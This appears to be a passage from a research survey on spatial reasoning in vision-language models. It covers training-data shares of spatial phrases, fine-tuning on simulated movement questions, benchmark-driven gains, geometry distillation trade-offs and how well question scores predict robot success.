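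Contrastive training does little to teach image-text models spatial relations. The model is given a batch of pictures and captions and must match them. If only one picture in the batch shows a mug and a laptop, the words "mug" and "laptop" are enough to find it. "Left of" matters only if the batch also contains a mug to the right of a laptop. A model can therefore do well on this objective without distinguishing prepositions, however many captions it sees.

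Newer models that generate text do much better on the same questions. Molmo's two 7-billion-parameter versions scored 75.5% and 87.6%, and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 98.3%. The amount of relational language in the training data doesn't explain the differences well, because LLaVA-1.5 has about twice Molmo's share but scored only 37.6% (7B) and 61.7% (13B). Part of Molmo's spatial training data was coordinates of objects in the picture. The word counts leave these out, but they may have helped the model learn spatial relations.

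The language model inside a vision-language model has also already learned from ordinary text, where spatial words are far more common than in captions. That text can teach the model that "left of" is transitive, as the results on formal reasoning suggest, without teaching it what "left of" looks like.

### Which relations the question sets contain

After training a model on captions, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. *SpaRE* (Ogezi and Shi, 2025) examined the public question sets used to fine-tune InternVL2, an open model family. Of their 30.7 million questions, 94% are yes-or-no questions about objects, all from one dataset. Visual Spatial Reasoning, in which every question concerns a relation, contributes 7,700, or one in 4,000.

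Ogezi and Shi used a small language model to pick out texts with spatial relations, then counted phrases in 29 groups. These are some of the groups' shares of all the matches:

| Group | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| right | 21.7 |
| left | 19.3 |
| on | 13.0 |
| in front | 10.6 |
| below | 8.3 |
| inside | 8.0 |
| far | 2.1 |
| near | 1.1 |
| facing | 0.6 |
| toward | 0.15 |
| through | 0.04 |
| between | 0.02 |

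The counts exaggerate the lead of "left" and "right" because the list includes "left", "left of" and "to the left of" as separate phrases, so a single use of the longest apparently counts three times. If only the shortest phrase in each group counted, "on" would come first, with "right", "left" and "in" close behind. A few groups would still dominate. Six groups make up 81% of the matches, while words for movement, such as "toward" and "through", are rare, and no group covers measurements.

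To add variety, Ogezi and Shi had a language model turn long, detailed descriptions of photographs into 3.4 million questions and answers. They started with about 1.6 million descriptions and kept the 455,000 that their filter marked as spatial. The filter caught only 54% of the spatial descriptions in a hand-checked sample of 100, so perhaps half of the original descriptions contained a spatial relation.

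Fine-tuning on these questions raised the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model from 44.6% to 93.4% on the What'sUp photographs with tables and chairs. The 7-billion-parameter model had already scored 99.5% on them. It gained more on 3DSRBench, a harder test of three-dimensional relations, but still rose only from 49.2% to 57.5%, while people score 95.7%. Ogezi and Shi attribute many of the remaining errors to questions that require somebody else's viewpoint, because the descriptions underlying their data nearly always take the viewer's. Training on ordinary relational language therefore seems to correct ordinary relational errors but leave many of the harder ones.

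Adding spatial words to captions does little good if the words are wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 to write new captions for six million pictures, as training data for image generators. The share of COCO captions containing "left" rose from 0.16% to 26.8%, but people who checked 2,768 sentences from the new captions judged a third of them incorrect.

### Static questions, then movement

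*SAT* avoids wrong labels by using simulated homes. Its training set has 127,000 static questions about relations, depth order and counting. Another 48,000 concern movement or a change of viewpoint, such as whether walking forward after a turn would bring the viewer closer to the sofa. The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on different mixtures and tested it on real photographs:

| Added training data | SAT's dynamic questions | CV-Bench (relations and counting) |
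|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 51.7 |
| 200,000 questions from relations labelled by people | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| Static questions from simulation | 46.0 | 66.4 |
| Static and dynamic questions from simulation | 54.9 | 75.6 |

*SAT* does not show that static training carries over to dynamic questions. The dynamic test has only 150 questions with two options each, so random guessing would average 50%. Static training added about seven correct answers, but the score stayed below chance.

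There is better evidence in the other direction. Adding dynamic questions raised the score on CV-Bench by another 9 points, and accuracy at judging which of two objects is nearer to a third rose from 54.2% to 73.0%. The extra questions also made the training set larger, but the team reports gains even when the mixed set was no bigger than the static one. As the team added more data, the benefit of static questions levelled off, while mixtures with dynamic questions kept improving the model. The team did not report training on dynamic questions alone, so their effect without static ones is unknown.

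A plausible reason is that a model can answer many static questions from where objects appear in the image. To predict which object will be closer after a turn and a step, the model needs to represent roughly where the objects are in the room, which also helps with static questions about closeness.

Gains on questions about movement itself were much larger in simulation than in photographs. The fully trained LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.7% on simulated dynamic questions and 54.9% on real ones. A video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, scored 63.4% on the real questions, which is the score expected from solving about a quarter of them and guessing the rest.

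### Learning to imagine a movement

FlowBench's training set is more than twice as large, with 420,000 questions about objects moved in simulated homes. Fine-tuning on it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 46.9% to 76.3% on new simulated scenes and from 42.7% to 59.6% on photographs of robot tabletops. Two other open models of similar size gained at least as much on the photographs. The models saw no real pictures in this training, and a tabletop looks very different from a simulated living room, so they must have learned something general.

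The gains for Qwen3-VL-8B on photographs were very uneven:

| Question about the scene after the movement | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest three objects | 7.0 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Within a distance threshold or not | 50.0 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Closer to | 26.7 | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| Left or right | 50.0 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| Closer to the camera or not | 50.0 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Hidden or visible | 50.0 | 37.2 | 31.9 |
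| Number of objects within a threshold | 25.1 | 38.2 | 29.5 |

Two of the three largest gains are on relational questions, and the third is on a metric question. The simulated training set had no questions about which object is closer to the camera, which probably explains why the score on those questions barely changed. The training set did include counting objects within a threshold distance, and the model's score on that task rose from 24.5% to 57.3% on simulated scenes but fell on photographs. The model transferred its ability to judge one distance against a threshold, but not its ability to do so for several objects at once.

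After the fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison between imagining a movement and seeing its result. On photographs, the model scored 73.6% when it saw the result and 59.6% when it had to imagine it. Training had improved its reading of real scenes, but the gap was about the same, at 14.0 points compared with 13.1 before.

In simulated scenes the gap disappeared, and the model did slightly better when imagining movements (76.3%) than when seeing them (73.9%). Liu and colleagues suspect a bias from training, where the model had practised only on movements it couldn't see. This makes the simulated result weak evidence of a general skill.

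A version of the model trained on written reasoning scored 47.8% on photographs, 11.8 points below the version trained to answer directly. It also scored slightly below the original model when that model was prompted to reason, so training in simulation didn't improve the model's written reasoning on photographs.

### Gains that stay on the benchmark

Wu and colleagues compared older and newer versions of two open model families on VSI-Bench, which uses videos of rooms, and on their own OpenBench, which is mostly outdoors. The newer InternVL3.5-38B beat InternVL2-40B by 24.1 points on VSI-Bench and by 4 points on OpenBench (26.9 against 22.9).

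The newer model had a mean relative accuracy of 7.7 out of 100 on outdoor questions about the distance between two objects, compared with 19.2 for its predecessor. The comparison is informative because the two benchmarks word the question identically. Newer InternVL models of other sizes also did worse on this question than their predecessors, as did Qwen3-VL-32B, which scored 11.5 compared with 24.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

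According to Wu and colleagues, the developers of InternVL3.5 reported adding spatial questions similar to those in the benchmarks to its training data. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models fitted the statistical patterns of indoor tests. This would explain the distance scores if the newer models had learned to give answers that suit rooms, where objects are seldom more than a few metres apart. But they inferred this conclusion from scores, and nobody retrained InternVL3.5 without those questions to check it.

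Some of the gain is real. InternVL3.5-38B improved on all three of OpenBench's movement tasks and on judging directions from another spot, but it got worse at judging the distance between objects and the distance from the camera. The *ReVSI* results for specially trained models also suggest that the gain is partly real, since VST-7B kept some of its lead over its base model, though less than half, once the questions and answer keys changed.

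### When more data confuse the model

Zhang and colleagues found that training on a broader mixture of scenes can make a model perform worse. The Qwen2.5-VL model they trained to locate objects scored 45.7 on new ScanNet rooms when its training data came from ScanNet alone, but 35.4 on the same rooms when the data also included five other collections.

Each collection used different cameras, and a model that isn't told which one took a picture has to compromise between their focal lengths. The drop was smaller for VG-LLM, which also receives features from a program trained on geometry and went only from 46.5 to 46.0 with the mixed data.

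Zhang and colleagues then gave VG-LLM three kinds of help and tested it on pictures enlarged by 20%, which has the effect of a different lens:

| Help given | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.1 |
| The direction in which each patch of the picture lies from the camera | 41.2 |
| Training pictures altered to imitate other cameras | 42.0 |
| Depth information from a program trained on over 10 million pictures | 43.1 |
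| Directions and depth information | 44.3 |
| All three | 52.1 |

The altered pictures added 7.8 points when the model already had the other two kinds of help, but only 2.9 points on their own. Data from varied cameras became much more useful once the model had a way to take the camera into account. This is the clearest case of a model's design limiting what it can learn from more examples, though it concerns positions in metres, not relations such as left and right.

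### What a model loses when it learns geometry

Another way to teach a model geometry is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the internal activity of another. In Nguyen, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View Relational Distillation for Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models*, the teacher was VGGT, the program that works out camera positions. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on spatial questions, with and without making it imitate VGGT, and tested both versions on VSI-Bench:

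| Task | Fine-tuning only | With imitation of VGGT |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two objects | 43.6 | 51.3 |
| Direction from a given spot | 68.9 | 74.5 |
| Size of the room | 63.7 | 69.1 |
| Which object is closest | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| Route planning | 40.7 | 37.6 |
| Number of objects | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Size of an object | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| Order in which objects appear | 38.5 | 19.6 |

The average barely changed, from 57.7 to 57.0, because gains on distance, direction and room size nearly offset a large drop on order of appearance. To say whether the microwave or the sofa appears first, a model has to recognise each of them by name. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model's internal representation of the patches showing a microwave no longer matched its representation of the word "microwave". Training the model to imitate VGGT had moved its visual representations away from the form that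 the language half could use.

Zhang and colleagues' camera-aware model, which also learned from a geometry program, shows a similar pattern on VSI-Bench. It beat the published VG-LLM on distance, room size and finding the closest object, but scored 20.2 on order of appearance, compared to VG-LLM's 36.4. Other differences between the models could have contributed to these results.

This trade-off can be avoided. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a looser form of imitation, in which the model copies only VGGT's measure of how similar patches are across different views of the scene. If two photographs show the same corner of a table, the model should represent those patches similarly, but it can do so in a way that suits language. This version beat both of the others by at least 2.2 points on VSI-Bench. VLM-3R, which keeps a separate geometry program attached to the language model, scored 0.5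 points higher than the best version of this method, but it is much larger.

### Missing data, design, or training for the test

Mallahnezhad and colleagues describe a hypothesis common among people who build spatial datasets, that models do poorly on spatial questions because they have seen too few spatial examples. They caution that successful fine-tuning doesn't rule out model design or the training objective as causes. Their caution is justified, but each explanation is more plausible for some kinds of question than for others.

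Small open models seem to do badly on plain relations, distance comparisons and simple thresholds mainly because they lack training data. Training on a few hundred thousand accurate examples, with no change to the models' design, produced large gains on pictures unlike those in the training set. Examples of relations were as scarce as examples of other spatial concepts, and early models were poor at relations. Later models may be good at "left" and "on" more because developers deliberately trained them on relations than because relations naturally suit language. If so, models are good at relations partly because benchmarks concentrate on them, although no experiment here tests this directly.

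To estimate distances in metres, models need more than additional training data. Without information about the camera, extra examples can contradict one another, so a model needs both pictures from many cameras and a design that supplies or estimates the camera information.

The evidence is least settled for imagined movement. The gap that remained after training on 420,000 simulated examples might be a limit of the model, or it might close with examples from real scenes. GPT-6 Astra's gap on the same photographs is only 3.1 points, so a fixed limit on this whole type of model is unlikely, but OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data.

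Training aimed at benchmarks explains why some of the weaknesses seemed to be disappearing faster than they were, but not why they arose. It may also have made newer models worse on outdoor distances.

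## Tests whose answer is not a phrase about position

A model that correctly chooses "left of" to describe a mug's position relative to a laptop may still be unable to draw the desk they are on, plan a path around it or guide a robot's hand to the mug. Researchers have tested such abilities by requiring a drawing, a map, a route, a movement, or a judgement about several views of one room.

### Answers drawn as pictures

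*Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpatialGen-Bench, 470 questions in 14 tasks that models can answer in text or in pictures. To show where a hand could grasp an object, for example, a text model lists coordinates, while an image generator paints over the part to grasp. Each task has a fixed drawing format, such as a shaded map for depth or a line for a path. A parser, usually a simple program, converts the drawing into an answer, and the original benchmark's rule scores that answer.

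The team tested 20 systems that answer in text and 11 that answer in pictures. People scored 87.8. The best text system was GPT-5.4, with 61.0, and the best picture system was OpenAI's GPT Image 2, with 54.5. The tasks fall into four levels:

| Level | Examples of tasks | Humans | GPT-5.4, in text | GPT Image 2, in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | counting, depth order, comparing sizes | 97.4 | 74.6 | 69.6 |
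| Understanding | checking a relation, taking another viewpoint | 85.7 | 44.3 | 47.1 |
| Reasoning | predicting a change, judging whether an object fits | 77.9 | 56.6 | 41.8 |
| Interaction | planning a path, choosing where to grasp | 87.6 | 69.7 | 56.8 |

Both systems were furthest behind people at the level that includes relations. On the relation-checking task, the best of all the systems scored 57% and people scored 89%. These scores are consistent with a 35-question task on which the best system got about 20 right and people got about 31. If the questions are true-or-false, as they are in Visual Spatial Reasoning, one of the sources, guessing would score 50%.

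Drawing helped most with depth, where systems that answer with pictures beat those that answer in text by an average of 19 points. They led by 7 points on relations. SenseNova-Vision, a model that can answer either way, scored 50 points higher on depth when it drew its answers than when it wrote them. Text systems did better at counting, comparing sizes, predicting changes and judging fit. Wang and colleagues conclude that drawing helps when the answer could be seen in a picture, and that text helps when the answer takes further steps to work out. The two groups also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the answer format.

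GPT Image 2 solved 71 of the 192 questions that GPT-5.4 missed. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, but a text-only test would have recorded none of the 71 correct answers.

The 6.5-point gap between the two best systems is not reliable. When general vision-language models interpreted the same drawings, the picture systems' scores changed by 5 to 6 points on average, and a different system came first with two of the three interpreters. The drawings were usually clear, and 88% of the answers not counted as correct were readable drawings of the wrong answer.

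The team also tested 50 questions from each of six other benchmarks. On EmbSpatial-Bench, where every question is relational, GPT-5.4 scored 82% answering in text and GPT Image 2 scored 42% answering in pictures. On RoboAfford, which tests interaction with objects, GPT Image 2 scored 64% and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. A benchmark of plain relational questions therefore favours systems that answer in words.

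### Floor plans

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* requires an AI agent to turn about 20 photographs of an apartment into a floor plan. The agent works through 50 apartments and can keep notes from one to the next. A random plan would score 0 and a perfect one 1. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 0.586, the same as the human score, though the comparison is approximate because people drew only 12 of the apartments. GPT-5.5, one of the three leading models when Andon Labs released the benchmark in May, scored 0.362.

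Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. If $A$ is the set of true connections and $B$ the set in the agent's plan, this part is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a hall connects to a kitchen, a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom, and the agent draws the kitchen connected to the living room instead of the hall. Three connections appear in both plans and five appear in at least one, so $J = 3/5 = 0.6$.

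The other half of the score covers the number of doors in each room (20%), how densely the rooms connect overall (10%), the number of rooms (10%), the number of doors (5%) and orientation (5%). No part measures lengths or areas. Andon Labs also treats a mirror-image plan as equal to the original, so an agent that swapped left and right throughout would lose no points.

The answer is a drawing, but most of the score is for a relation, "connects to". The task still requires more than an ordinary relational question does, because the agent has to combine 20 partial views into one layout. A robot could use such a layout to plan a route but, like the household robot in Forbus's example, could not tell whether it would fit through the doors with a bicycle.

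### Do question scores predict what a robot does?

To build a robot controller, developers often take a vision-language model and add a component that outputs movements instead of words. They call the result a vision-language-action model, or a policy. If question-answering tests measure what a robot needs, models that score higher on them should make better policies.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted nine open models into robot policies by the same method, which added less than 1% to each model's size. They trained the policies on the same recordings of robots and measured their success in three simulators. They then calculated the correlation between success and the original models' average scores on question-answering benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that success rises exactly in line with the scores, and 0 would mean that there is no linear relation.

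| Simulator | Tasks | Correlation with question scores |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin | up to five tabletop tasks in a row | 0.84 |
| SimplerEnv | picking up a carrot, an aubergine or a spoon, and stacking cubes | −0.36 |
| Libero | ten long tabletop tasks | −0.19 |

The negative correlations are weak evidence of a negative relation, because with nine models each is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one. The question scores also cover much more than spatial tasks. For six of the models, they average 18 benchmarks, including VSI-Bench and OmniSpatial but also tests of mathematics and of reading text in pictures. For the other three, Zhang and colleagues approximated the scores from a few specialised tests.

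*Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.15 between question scores and success on SimplerEnv across eight models. It took the models and their robot results from *VLM4VLA*, so this is not independent confirmation.

Their own measure did better, with a correlation of 0.68 on the same eight models. It uses recorded episodes in which a robot arm carries out an instruction. For each episode, the researchers find the ten others whose picture and instruction the model represents most similarly, and the ten with the most similar arm movements. The more the two lists overlap, the higher the score. Two kitchens can look quite different but require the same reach, and a model that represents them similarly gives a controller useful information.

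Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on questions about sizes, positions and distances, which improved its VSI-Bench performance by about 15%. A robot policy built from the fine-tuned model completed an average of 3.85 of the five tasks on Calvin, compared with 3.86 for a policy built from the original model. The six other kinds of extra training they tried did not improve control either. But success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when they trained a model's vision encoder to predict robot movements, then kept the encoder fixed while training the policy. They infer that answering questions and controlling an arm require different visual detail.

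*SITE* reports a positive relation between performance on its spatial questions and on a robot manipulation task. *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that did well on questions about space also did well on questions about robot tasks, such as choosing a plan or a path. Both sets of questions are multiple-choice, however, and the benchmark did not involve controlling a robot. GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.7% on the planning questions without any pictures, about twice the chance level, so the two sets of scores may be related partly because both depend on general reasoning.

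*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, because its questions are relational and concern the same simulated homes in which the robot acts. The questions ask about directions and compare distances or sizes. Across 14 manipulation tasks, one model's accuracy on the questions about each task had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.71 with the success of policies built on that model, depending on the policy. The relation was weak for ten navigation tasks.

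These figures compare tasks, not models. The robot tended to do worse on tasks whose questions the model got wrong more often, perhaps because some scenes are harder to make out. Chen and colleagues also had five models write programs to control the robot, which allows a comparison between models. These programs could use a depth camera.

| Model | Relational questions about single pictures | Tasks completed |
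|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 82.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 77.8 | 33.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.8 | 5.1 |

The questions separate the three strong models from the two weak ones but don't rank the strong ones correctly. Skill at programming could explain the same pattern.

### The case for relational tests

The best reason to test relational words is that people use them to give instructions. They say "reach the second tool from the left" and rarely give coordinates. Robots have trouble working out which object such words describe. When *GeoMind* (2026) named the target object and marked it in the picture, one policy's success rose from 11.3% to 39.2%. A scripted program that knew the right targets succeeded 99.3% of the time, so the tasks were feasible.

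A good score on relational questions does not guarantee that a robot will follow relational instructions. Chen and colleagues trained a robot policy on recordings, then tested it in the same layouts by asking for a different object. In one scene, the robot had learned to reach for a bag of crisps. When asked for the largest food item, which was a box of oatmeal, it still reached for the crisps. In 700 such trials, the robot went for the right object 16% of the time and committed to a wrong one 70% of the time. When a dot marked the right object, the robot went for it 38% of the time.

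The policy had learned to act on how a scene looked and mostly ignored the words. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12 other policies, whose success depended on how they represented the picture and hardly at all on how they represented the instruction. *Spa-Bench* (2026) tested policies on a real robot, and they succeeded less often when the objects were in unfamiliar arrangements. The remedy is to keep the scene the same and change the instruction, much as Kamath and colleagues kept the mug and table and changed the preposition.

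Another defence, which Liu and colleagues make in their survey, is that relations are a necessary first step. The results of the two small Qwen models fit this, since they answered only about half of the relational questions and completed about 5% of the tasks. General training on pictures and text also matters, since a policy that Zhang and colleagues trained without it completed 1.4 tasks on Calvin instead of 3.9. But the best policy on SimplerEnv came from Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, which its developers had built to locate objects rather than to answer general questions. Even if relations do come first, benchmarks that include them should also test what comes next.

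Defenders can also argue that a machine needs only the relation from the model, because a depth camera can supply the distances. Liang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a walking robot on this principle in *Humanoid Whole-Body Manipulation via Active Spatial Brain and Generalizable Action Cerebellum*. They first tested four vision-language models on three tasks. In one, the model puts nine shuffled pictures of neighbouring parts of a scene back into a three-by-three grid. In another, it steers a camera until it finds a hidden or out-of-view object. In the third, it plots points on the ground that lead the robot past obstacles to a target.

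| Percentage | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures put back in place | 94.1 | 95.2 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Hidden object found | 82.4 | 88.2 | 94.1 | 70.0 |
| Path at a suitable distance from obstacles | 30.4 | 57.9 | 64.9 | 17.5 |
| Path without a collision | 55.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 | 33.3 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models are excellent at coarse, relational reasoning and poor at fine measurement. The tasks support this only loosely. None has a relational phrase as its answer, and a model may be able to solve the picture grid by matching edges. The path scores depend on a strict definition that counts a path as unsuitable if it stays too far from the obstacles, even though the robot would arrive safely. The last row combines the study's categories to show collision avoidance alone, and on that measure Gemini 3 Flash did almost as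 well as it did at finding hidden objects.

The team gave the measuring to other parts of the robot. The model picks out the target in the picture. A depth camera then maps the obstacles and a standard search program finds the path. Close to the target, another program works out the smallest adjustment that brings the object within reach, which the team defines as

$$\lVert p_{\text{object}} - p_{\text{shoulder}} \rVert \le 0.8\,L$$

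where $L$ is the length of the robot's arm and the left-hand side is the distance from its shoulder to the object. If the arm were 60 cm long, an object 40 cm from the shoulder would be in reach and one 70 cm away would not, though both might be "in front of" the robot.

Adding the reach program raised success at fetching objects past obstacles from 16.7% to 70.0%. These percentages are rough because each setting had only 10 to 30 attempts, but the difference is large. The argument from tools is therefore largely right for distances, as the gains from supplying geometry to the models in OpenBench also suggest, but it does not cover abilities that a depth reading cannot replace.

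### Abilities that relational scores leave unmeasured

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if several views show the same unchanged room. It uses 1,000 sets of four computer-rendered pictures. In each set, three pictures show a room from different places, and the fourth shows the same room after an edit, such as turning a chair. The model has to pick out the edited picture and explain the choice.

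Spotting a difference between the pictures isn't enough. In one set of four, two pictures lack a basketball, but only one of them is wrong, because it shows the empty place where the ball should be. That place is out of view in the other. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) uses the same contrast in pairs of pictures, by adding an object to one picture in a spot that the other either does or does not show.

Ten people, who each answered a share of the questions, scored 83.3%. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7%, and 34.9% if only answers with a valid explanation count. The five other models scored between 14% and 24%, below the 25% that guessing would earn. The likely reason is that Cao and colleagues included unchanged views that look as though something has been altered, and these drew the models to wrong answers. The results vary greatly with the kind of edit:

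| Edit | Humans | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 97.0 | 92.1 |
| An object replaced or recoloured | 97.0 | 83.2 |
| Room mirrored | 95.0 | 64.4 |
| Object removed | 98.0 | 61.4 |
| Object moved | 71.6 | 27.2 |
| Object turned | 76.0 | 7.2 |

The model did best on edits that a verbal description of the room would reveal, such as a lamp and a vase changing places. A sentence like "the chair is left of the table" stays true if the chair turns on the spot, and may stay true if it moves 30 cm. A model could therefore answer every question about left and right correctly without any record of which way the chair faces. People also found turns and small moves hardest, so part of the pattern comes from how visible the changes are.

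On a set of 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 40% when prompted to compare landmarks between the views, and 61% when also given each camera's exact position and lens settings. With this camera data, its score on questions about moved objects rose from 20% to 70%, but it still got 11 of the 18 questions about turned objects wrong.

Training can improve this judgement. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 questions with explanations, and its score rose from 21.9% to 41.8% on unseen rooms and from 23.9% to 58.2% on turned objects. However, its success often depended on the order of the pictures, and it answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly in all four orders tested.

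Matching an object across cameras is another gap. Robots often carry several cameras, and a controller has to recognise that the cup in one picture is the same cup in another. Feng and colleagues tested this with five-option questions, on which GPT-5 scored 29% and people scored 95%. They also found that a high score on general single-picture benchmarks did not reliably carry over to their questions.

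Relational scores also don't show whether a model can tell if an action would work. "The handle is on the front of the drawer" can be true whether the drawer opens or is stuck. *Robobench* (2025) scores a robot's plan by having a model work through it step by step, and a plan that pushes a drawer inwards to open it gets no credit for completing the task. Questions about physical consequences are scarce even in benchmarks meant for robots. *Bridging VLMs and Embodied Intelligence with Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization* (2025) sorted the questions in existing benchmarks by type, and 979 (3.5%) concerned physical and causal reasoning, while another 632 concerned what objects are for and how to use them.

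Most of the tests above supply the pictures, so they don't measure whether a model can choose where to look. The camera-steering task for the humanoid robot is an exception. *VABench* (2026) goes further by requiring a single model to gather the views it needs, convert what it sees into arm movements of a specific length, and adjust each movement based on the result of the previous one.
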